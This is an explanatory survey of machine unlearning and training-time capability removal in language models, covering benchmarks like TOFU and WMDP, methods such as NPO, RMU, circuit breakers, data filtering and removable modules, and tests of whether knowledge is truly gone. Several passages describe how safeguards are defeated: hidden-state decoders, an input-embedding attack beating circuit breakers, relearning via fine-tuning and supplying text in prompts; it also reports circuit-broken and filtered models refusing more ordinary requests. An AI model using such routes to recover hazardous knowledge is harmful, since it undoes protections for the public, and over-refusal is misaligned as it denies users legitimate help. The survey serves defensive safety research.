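A person who wants a private detail deleted doesn't want a false one in its place, so developers turn to unlearning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else, and researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the ones to be forgotten.

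TOFU measures forgetting with a truth ratio, which divides the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers by its probability for a reworded correct answer, both adjusted for length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, even if it no longer repeats the original sentence. A statistical test compares these ratios with those of the comparison model. TOFU also tests whether the model can still answer questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

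The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after question *x*, the method minimises the loss

*L*(GA) = average of log π(*y*|*x*) over the forget set,

which makes the listed answers less and less likely. Nothing tells it when to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that an answer the model has already forgotten can keep pushing the weights as hard as before. In their tests the model soon produced gibberish and lost its other knowledge.

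Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse ones, in this case the answers to forget. Let *r* be the probability of an answer divided by its probability before unlearning began. The loss is

*L*(NPO) = (2/*β*) × average of log(1 + *r*ᵝ) over the forget set,

where *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step for each answer, multiplied by 2*r*ᵝ/(1 + *r*ᵝ). This factor starts at 1. With *β* = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth, so forgotten answers almost stop affecting the weights. As *β* approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

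Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results with negative preference optimization (NPO) when making a model forget half of the TOFU dataset, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. NPO is gentler than gradient ascent, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly.

### One statement or everything about a person

TOFU is less suited to testing the deletion of single facts than its question-and-answer format suggests. Its forget sets contain all 20 answers about each chosen author, and the facts to be kept are about other people. A method could therefore pass by reacting only to the author's name, which GPT-4 was instructed to include in every question it generated. The method would never have to forget an author's birthplace while remembering their books.

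Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish forgetting an instance, such as the statement "Ron is 16 years old", from forgetting a domain, such as everything about Harry Potter. For an instance, the literal forget set contains only training texts identical to the statement, while the ideal set also includes paraphrases and statements that follow from it. They argue that TOFU's fixed templates tend to make models suppress surface patterns while keeping the information. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues have the model itself write varied versions of each statement to be forgotten.

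Wu and colleagues tested whether unlearning can remove some facts about a person from a model and keep others. They used 862 facts about 100 invented people and chose 100 facts at random for deletion, so a paragraph about one person usually mixed facts to delete with facts to keep. Unlearning was much harder when the model had learned the facts from such mixed paragraphs than when the facts to delete filled whole passages. It also worked better when the original training text stated each fact in several wordings. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers keep material that someone may later want deleted in separate training texts. That could work for a company fine-tuning a model on its own customer records, but much less well for web text, where a person's birthplace and career often appear in the same sentence.

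## Targeting concepts: unlearning inside the model's representations

A developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of a whole subject, such as biological weapons, can't list every fact the model has learned about it, let alone every way of asking about those facts. Some unlearning methods therefore act on the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input. At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long.

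"Aspirin thins the blood" and "acetylsalicylic acid slows clotting" share no words, but a model that treats them as the same claim must at some point encode them in similar ways. An intervention on that shared encoding should cover wordings that nobody listed. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to attacks. An attacker can disguise a harmful request in many ways, but the model still has to pass through the internal states that produce the harmful answer. Developers who target those states would need examples of bad answers, but wouldn't have to anticipate every prompt that might elicit one.

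### What counts as a concept

Researchers define concepts in at least four ways. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as all the subject-relation-object triples known to the model in which an entity, such as Harry Potter, is the subject or the object. After unlearning, the model should never state one of these triples unless the prompt already does. Nobody can check every prompt, so the paper tests two cases. When asked who defeated Voldemort, the model shouldn't name Harry Potter, and when asked where Harry Potter studied, it shouldn't name Hogwarts. The model lists its own triples for unlearning, so developers don't need the original training documents.

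This definition omits procedures (such as how to make a bomb), which Yamashita and colleagues leave to future work. It also omits facts about the books that don't involve Harry Potter himself, such as who founded Hogwarts.

Xu and colleagues define a domain with a function φ that assigns every text to a subject. The forget set for Harry Potter contains each training text *x* with φ(*x*) = "Harry Potter", and the ideal set again adds paraphrases. This definition covers the founders of Hogwarts and could also cover procedures. But it does not specify how φ should classify a text that belongs to two subjects, such as a paper on virus transmission that is relevant to both vaccines and weapons.

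Researchers can also define a concept as whatever a set of documents is about. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used biology papers and passages from GitHub to represent hazardous knowledge. But virology papers also contain ordinary biology and the usual phrases of scientific writing, so the documents don't specify exactly what the model should unlearn. Li and colleagues measured the result by the model's accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and serve as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge.

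Finally, a concept can be a direction in the space of representations, where a vector's position along the direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. This makes the target precise enough for algebra, but a single direction may capture only part of a subject. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) compared a model's internal activity on harmful prompts with its activity on harmless prompts about the same topics. Suppressing the one direction that best separated them left accuracy on WMDP at about 52%, while suppressing eight lowered it to 41%. Suppressing 16 helped very little more. These directions also overlapped with those the model used for ordinary tasks, by 0.19 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (fully shared).

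### Erasing a direction

The best-known method for removing a direction is least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. Let *X* be a representation and let *Z* be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. Among all functions *f* that consist of a linear map and a constant shift, LEACE finds the one that minimises

E‖*f*(*X*) − *X*‖² subject to Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*) = 0.

It therefore removes the representation's covariance with the concept while changing the representation as little as possible. Afterwards, no linear classifier can use the representation to predict *Z* with a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

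For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains. The formula is simple if the coordinates of *X* are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Let *s* be the unit vector that points from the average representation without the concept to the average with it. Then

*f*(*x*) = *x* − (*s*·*x*)*s*.

For example, if *s* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), then *s*·*x* is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *s*. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common technique for steering models is this special case of LEACE when it is used to delete a concept.

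The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and a language model's later layers aren't linear. Erasure can also damage anything else that shares the direction. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied a small network that stores 16 features in four numbers, with two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one direction. Erasing B with LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error on A.

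### RMU: pushing representations towards a random vector

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed, doesn't need to find the direction that encodes a concept. It picks a random unit vector *u* before training and keeps it fixed. As *LLM Unlearning* writes it, the method then fine-tunes the model to minimise

*L* = ‖*h*(*x*F) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*x*R) − *h*₀(*x*R)‖²,

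averaged over forget-set texts *x*F and retain-set texts *x*R. Here *h* is the representation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and *h*₀ is the representation at the same layer of the original model. The number *c* sets the length of the random vector and *α* the weight of the retain term.

Suppose that each representation had only two numbers and that *cu* = (6, 8). Texts about two viruses might start at (2, 1) and (1, 3), and training would push both towards (6, 8). If it succeeded completely, the later layers would receive the same vector for both texts, so their output couldn't depend on which virus a question was about. The retain term penalises any change to the representations of ordinary text.

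No term in the loss refers to biology or danger, so in practice the target is whatever distinguishes the forget set from the retain set. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but they used general Wikipedia text instead because unlearning worked better when the forget and retain sets had clearly different content. Using Wikipedia text does little to train the model to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

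Li and colleagues report detailed results for a variant called CUT. It replaces the random vector with the change in a model's internal activity when a prompt describes the model as a novice at a subject rather than an expert.

| Zephyr-7B, accuracy | Before | After CUT |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% |

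The method didn't train on the WMDP questions, so the forgetting spread from the documents to questions nobody had listed as targets. Accuracy fell similarly on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld from publication as too sensitive. These results support the case for targeting concepts. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, though it retained college biology. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

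RMU can also respond partly to individual words instead of the concept it is meant to target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that models treated with RMU or similar methods may misbehave when a single token from the forget set appears in a harmless question. The effect is similar to filtering with a list of banned words, except that answers are garbled instead of blocked.

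### Circuit breaking: turning representations away from where they were

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced, drops the random vector. It requires only that the representation of harmful text become orthogonal (at right angles) to what it was. Let *x*S be a text from the harmful set and *x*R one from the retain set. At step *t* of *T*, the loss is

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) max(0, cos(*h*₀(*x*S), *h*(*x*S))) + *α*(*t*/2*T*)‖*h*₀(*x*R) − *h*(*x*R)‖.

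The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. If a harmful text had the representation (3, 4), moving it to (4, −3) would reduce the first term to zero. Because of the maximum in the formula, turning it further would not reduce the term any more. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

The harmful set includes harmful answers without the requests that led to them, so that the model learns to respond to its own output. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the retain set includes refusals as well as ordinary conversations, which helps preserve the refusals. The method therefore targets a kind of output more than a body of knowledge. A model with circuit breakers may still contain the chemistry knowledge used in a harmful answer, but its output may break down when it starts to write that answer.

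Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using harmful requests made directly and with nine types of attack. The model complied with an average of 3.8% of these requests, down from 38.1%, although the training data contained none of the attacks. Its score for ordinary conversation barely changed, but it refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%. Schwinn (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that these results may overestimate the models' robustness, after a modified attack on their input embeddings succeeded every time.

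Zou and colleagues also tested how far the protection spreads between subjects by dividing the harmful texts into six categories and training a separate model on each. Protection was strong within the trained category, and in other categories it depended largely on how similar they were to the training data. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities gave wider protection than training on cybercrime. Circuit breaking can therefore cover many wordings that aren't in the training examples but still miss subjects that the examples don't represent.

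### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that CUT does more than hide knowledge. First, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to pick the right answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's representations at each layer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. Second, an automated attack that had extracted answers from the original model in under 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500.

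*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a later informal research note, weakens this conclusion. It found that RMU works mostly by adding a lot of noise to the model's activations when the topic is hazardous. Removing the noise restored coherent text and much, but not all, of the knowledge.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful probe in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They trained a small decoder for each layer of an unlearned model to write out answers from that layer's hidden states, using 80% of the forget-set questions for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, WMDP's biology questions and MUSE-News (a benchmark for forgetting news articles), the decoders recovered substantial information that the models no longer gave in their answers.

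One MUSE-News question asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder at layer 28 recovered the correct year, 2005.

RMU scored 31.2% on the usual test, WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where lower is better and NPO scored 42.5%. But RMU leaked more than NPO when generating free-form text. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a method can pass a multiple-choice test just by disturbing how the model ranks the four answer letters.

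### Why a quiet output proves little

A language model turns its final hidden state *h* into a score for every word in its vocabulary by computing *Wh* + *b*, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5.

Suppose *h* contains a component *mv*, where *v* is a fixed direction and *m* is +1 if the right answer is 2005 and −1 if it is 2004. If *Wv* has the same value λ for every word, then *m* raises or lowers all scores by the same amount and has no effect on the output, but anyone who can read *h* can still recover the year.

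Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version. Let *S* be the sensitive information, *Z* the next word and *C* the text so far. Let *μ* be the average position along *v* for a given value of *S*, and *ε* the largest amount by which any entry of *Wv* differs from a common value. If the rest of the hidden state is independent of *S* and the noise along *v* is Gaussian with variance *τ*², then

I(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ *ε*² Var(*μ*) and I(*S*; *h*) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(*μ*)/*τ*²),

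where I measures shared information and N(*μ*) measures how widely *μ* is spread. Training can make *ε* zero by changing *W* alone, which silences the output without affecting the information in *h*. The theorem shows that this can happen, and the decoder experiments suggest that something similar does happen in practice.

Samanta and colleagues show another way this can happen. They trained their small network to stop reporting feature B while its internal representation stayed fixed. Detection of B fell to 0.505, which is chance level on a scale where 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the bias that sets the threshold for reporting B, raised detection to 0.815. In the suppressed network, B still raised its own score, but rarely above the threshold.

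When they let the representation change as well, a linear probe could barely detect B (0.508), but a more flexible probe still reached 0.718. A linear probe's failure to detect a concept, as in Li and colleagues' work, is therefore weak evidence that the concept has been removed. Samanta and colleagues caution that their results don't show that language models behave the same way.

### Restoration tests and what they measure

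Another way to test for removal is to restore part of the original model's internal activity and see whether the lost ability returns. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods this way, though in image classifiers rather than language models. Each classifier had to forget one class, such as birds. The researchers identified internal features specific to that class and moved their values in the unlearned model towards, and well past, their values in the original model.

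For eight of the 12 methods, this brought accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% in at least one layer on both datasets. One of the eight was retraining without the class, starting from a model that had already learned general features from a much larger image collection. Only a method that resets whole layers stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress information rather than delete it.

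That conclusion may be too strong, because the restored values come from the original model. *TULIP* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments that copy internal states between runs of a language model. The model that receives the state may complete the fact itself, and a model's later layers can read out a fact just as well even if that model never learned it. A successful restoration may therefore show only that the unlearned classifier can still turn bird features into the word "bird". Resetting layers could destroy that ability too, which might explain why the resetting method passed.

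In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy hidden states from the unlearned language model into the original and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer drops. Because the original model may supply the fact by itself, they repeat the measurement with states from a control model that was never trained on the material, and count only layers where this causes a clear drop. A layer's score is the first drop divided by the second, capped at 1. If states from the unlearned model lower the log-probability by 0.5 and those from the control model lower it by 2, the layer scores 0.25, which means most of the knowledge is still there.

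This score was better than any of 19 other measures at distinguishing 30 models that had learned the material from 30 that hadn't. Lee and colleagues then applied it to 150 models from eight unlearning methods, including RMU. They found knowledge that other measures missed, and the depth of erasure varied with the type of prompt even within a single method.

### When suppression may be enough

Suppression may be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private. Its users see only the model's output, so they can't train a decoder on the model's hidden states or restore a bias. Li and colleagues suggest that such a company could give the public the unlearned model and give approved virologists and security researchers the original, which would also reduce the harm from unlearning too much.

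This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the model not revealing the information in its output, and a single answer doesn't establish that. Reisizadeh and colleagues also measured leakage across 64 sampled answers to each question. On TOFU, the original model scored 84.3 and the RMU model scored 96.7, where higher scores mean more leakage. Users can repeat a question without access to the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can also fine-tune the model, and the defence no longer applies.

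Newer methods try to remove more. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains decoders on several layers during unlearning and penalises the model for whatever the best decoders can extract. After retraining on a small part of the forgotten MUSE-News articles, the PARS model scored 26.8 for verbatim recall, against 39.5 for the next best method. But on TOFU, PARS did no better than NPO after such retraining, and its score for 64 sampled answers was still 73.7. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU's changes are easy to reverse because they lie largely along the directions that representations use most. Its method therefore concentrates the changes in little-used directions.

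Other methods aim to be more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike, although harmful and harmless knowledge overlap. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models, with slightly better general knowledge. Das and Roy first locate the parts of a model that matter most for a hazardous subject, then suppress only the directions that ordinary tasks don't use. On Qwen3-8B, their method cut average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance, while plain gradient ascent kept 87.4% at a similar level of forgetting. Accuracy remained well above chance, and further training on the subject restored much of the knowledge, though more slowly than with other methods.

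## Targeting capabilities: controlling what the model learns in training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, but much of it often remains in the weights. Developers can instead control what the model learns, usually by filtering its training data. The main argument for this approach is that users can't get a model to reveal knowledge it never learned. Refusal training and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, so they have to work against every way of asking for it.

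Controlling what a model learns in training has the greatest advantage when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a classifier and train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Filtering training data by subject also covers facts that nobody thought to list. A model trained without virology papers lacks their findings and much of the material from which it could infer them.

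*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls separately trained models with different capabilities a gold standard for controlling who can use which capabilities. But a filter can only search a dataset for text, so developers have to decide which texts teach an ability and find a way to test whether the model lacks it.

### WMDP: a stand-in for hazardous capabilities

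A public test of whether a model can help build a weapon would be dangerous, so many studies use the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP, which cost Li and colleagues more than $200,000 to develop. Experts first described the stages of biological, chemical and cyber attacks, then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge. They left out anything too sensitive to publish.

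A low score on WMDP suggests a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is weaker evidence of danger because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model may be unable to combine the facts into the steps an attack requires. *Deep Ignorance* adds that real tasks in this area may also involve interpreting images and using software tools, which WMDP doesn't test.

WMDP isn't a pure test of knowledge either. On its biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. *Deep Ignorance* also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and each model picked the right option at least half the time. It then dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, leaving 868. Its model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the rest.

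They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options together. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and takes the most probable one as the model's choice.

### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on biology, using models with 6.9 billion weights that the researchers trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter has up to two stages:

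1. A program checks each document against a list of 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from the hazardous papers that accompany WMDP. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data.
2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those it judges hazardous. It learned to do this from about 198,000 labelled documents, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that it would recognise the subject outside scientific journals.

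Even with both stages, filtering adds less than 1% to the training computation. The keyword list errs on the side of removing too much. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The strong filter uses the keyword list alone. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase of 500 billion tokens and 9.36% from a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text. The weak filter adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

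| Training data | WMDP biology, hard-to-guess questions | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing gives about 25% in each column. The filtered models therefore performed at chance when a program scored the answers separately, but nine or ten points above chance when they could compare the options. Filtering lowered MMLU scores by less than two points.

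The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers. After 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, the models remained resistant to learning it. Earlier safeguards added after training had failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's representations of harmful text, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not improve their scores on hazardous biology.

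Each of these 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which is not a large amount of computation. The researchers suspect that an attacker would find it harder to collect good training material than to pay for the computation. They had a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers, but an attacker who wanted truly dangerous knowledge would have to assemble something similar. It is unclear how much the quality of that material matters.

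Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. To test this, a language model wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt because they could still read and use a biology text, even though they had not learned the facts in training. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from using the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

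How serious this failure is depends on what the model adds. The researchers note that a person who can search for the right passage could read it without a model. This point is strong if the model only repeats the passage, but weaker if the model also explains the passage or combines it with others.

They also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This had no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of hazardous biology.

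In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin above chance fell by a third. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well. They left testing resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

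Chen and colleagues also compared classifiers on documents written by a language model. They gave each an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of flagged documents that are actually harmful. A large model following written rules scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned one scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used it as a second check after the small one. This two-step filter was meant to lower the trained model's score on hazardous questions but slightly raised it, and the small classifier did better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones used for testing.

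### Filtering single tokens

Documents often mix subjects. A news story about a drought may mention salmonella, and a developer who filters whole documents must either keep that mention or discard the entire story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because small models can learn enough of it to show whether filtering works. They aimed to keep medical knowledge out of the models while preserving knowledge of related subjects, especially biology.

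Rathi and Radford's method needs a label for every token. To get these labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. A language model described each feature in words and sorted the descriptions, which left about 600 medical features. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these. Neighbouring tokens also count if they activate at least one, so the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a small classifier that needs little compute to reproduce the labels, and ran it on the full dataset.

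They compared two ways of using the labels. Consider the sentence "She caught the early train and took her warfarin at lunch."

- *Loss masking* leaves "warfarin" in the text, but the model gets no training signal for predicting it. The model can still use the word as context for predicting "at lunch", so it may learn something about it indirectly.
- *Removal* also replaces "warfarin" with a placeholder. The model never sees the word, but it has to learn from a sentence with a hole in it.

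Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* reaches loss *L* on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only *C*₀(*L*) to reach the same loss, then the slowdown is

*C* / *C*₀(*L*).

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Token filtering also harmed biology capability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical capability.

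The figure of 7,000 may overstate how well token filtering works, because the method directly withholds the training signal that this loss measures. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested how well the largest models answered questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other subjects. Models trained with token filtering answered open-ended health questions correctly roughly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

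When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by having it remove far more text. This also removes useful material, although larger models can learn more from what is left.

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and decline requests about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. However, the model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

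Rathi and Radford think a model trained with token removal only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. Consistent with this, their filtered models clearly represented the difference between medical and other text, but not between neurology and infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse requests about the whole missing subject, but would struggle to set different rules for different parts of it.

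### Confining a subject to removable weights

A filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public would have to train two models, which is very expensive at the largest scale. The model also learns from any hazardous document that the filter misses because of a labeling error. Two related methods address both problems by letting the model learn the hazardous subject, but only in weights that the developer can later remove.

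Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking (SGTM). To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. In this experiment, it was one of 32 attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 units in the feed-forward block.
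2. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, it uses all its weights to predict the text, but training changes only the reserved ones.
3. For a sample of the other articles, the method sets the reserved weights to zero while the model reads. This trains the rest of the model to work without them.
4. On all remaining text, which may include unlabelled biology, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
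5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The fourth step lets unlabelled biology change the general weights, but it mostly preserves the effect of the second step. By then the reserved weights already specialise in biology, so text on the subject activates them strongly and mostly changes them rather than the general weights. Researchers call this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues found direct evidence for it. When they ran a trained model on text without masking, text from the subject to be removed produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the others.

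They also measured how much gets past the reserved weights, using a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

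For data filtering, this figure is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters applied to Wikipedia. One removed only articles labelled as biology, while the stricter one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM made the model worse at biology than either filter did, but preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It also made training on general knowledge 5–6% less efficient.

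Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer has a large core block *E*₁ and a small extra module for each subject. If *h* is the layer's input, its output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, in half of the batches in the main experiment. More frequent updates would make the model better at virology but would let more of the subject into the core. When the model reads general text, training always updates the core, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

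After training, the developer switches modules on or off. The main experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code, so one training run produced a model with 16 possible settings. Several modules also worked well together, although the model had never trained with all of them on. The main alternative is to train a core model on filtered data and add a separate small adapter for each subject. With one adapter, it performed about as well as the modular model, but it generally got worse with several.

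Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched separately filtered models. When they hid half of the labels, the ratio on the subjects to be removed, where lower is better, was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for GRAM. Filtering treats unlabelled text as harmless, while GRAM lets all modules take part in training on it.

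A ratio of 0.60 means that the model predicted the removed subjects as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through training. Rathi and Radford found a far larger loss, a 7,000-fold slowdown, but the two figures aren't comparable. The specialised subjects made up only 1% of GRAM's training data, so even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of them to lose. Rathi and Radford also removed non-medical tokens from their medical test texts, so their result depended less on ordinary words that a model can predict without knowing any medicine.

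Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with up to five billion weights, and the gap between keeping and removing a subject widened as the models got larger. They did not test what happens when developers then train such a model as a chatbot. They also warn that some harmful and useful capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them.

### Training against a subject

Filtering normally leaves the removed documents unused. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them as negative examples while the model is still in training. Like Rathi and Radford's study, it targets medicine. It ranks web pages by medical content and removes the highest-scoring ones, which make up 20% of all tokens. The model trains normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages, which lowers the probability it assigns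 to their text.

Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here it alternates with ordinary training. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the two complement each other because gradient ascent works against medical predictions while ordinary training supports useful ones. Gradient ascent also worked better than six objectives that were more elaborate.

Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. Using the same averages for both made suppression look much stronger at first, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the models became much worse at biology.

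With 113 million weights, a model trained with DETER needed about three times as much medical fine-tuning as a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. With about one billion weights, it needed 20 times as much. At the larger size, DETER harmed the model's performance in biology somewhat more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did.

### How much fine-tuning brings a subject back

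Most of these studies measure resistance by the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs, but their figures differ enormously.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | WMDP biology questions | Filtered models still resistant after about 300 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia's biology articles | Filtering 85–92 million, SGTM 92 million, RMU 13 million |
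| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | Filtering 0.10 million, token filtering 0.23 million, DETER 2.09 million |

The tests of recovery probably explain much of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi stop fine-tuning the filtered model when it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so the attacker can catch up partly by teaching the filtered model how medical papers are written. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles, so learning the style helps the attacker less. It helps even less with WMDP's questions, which require specific facts.

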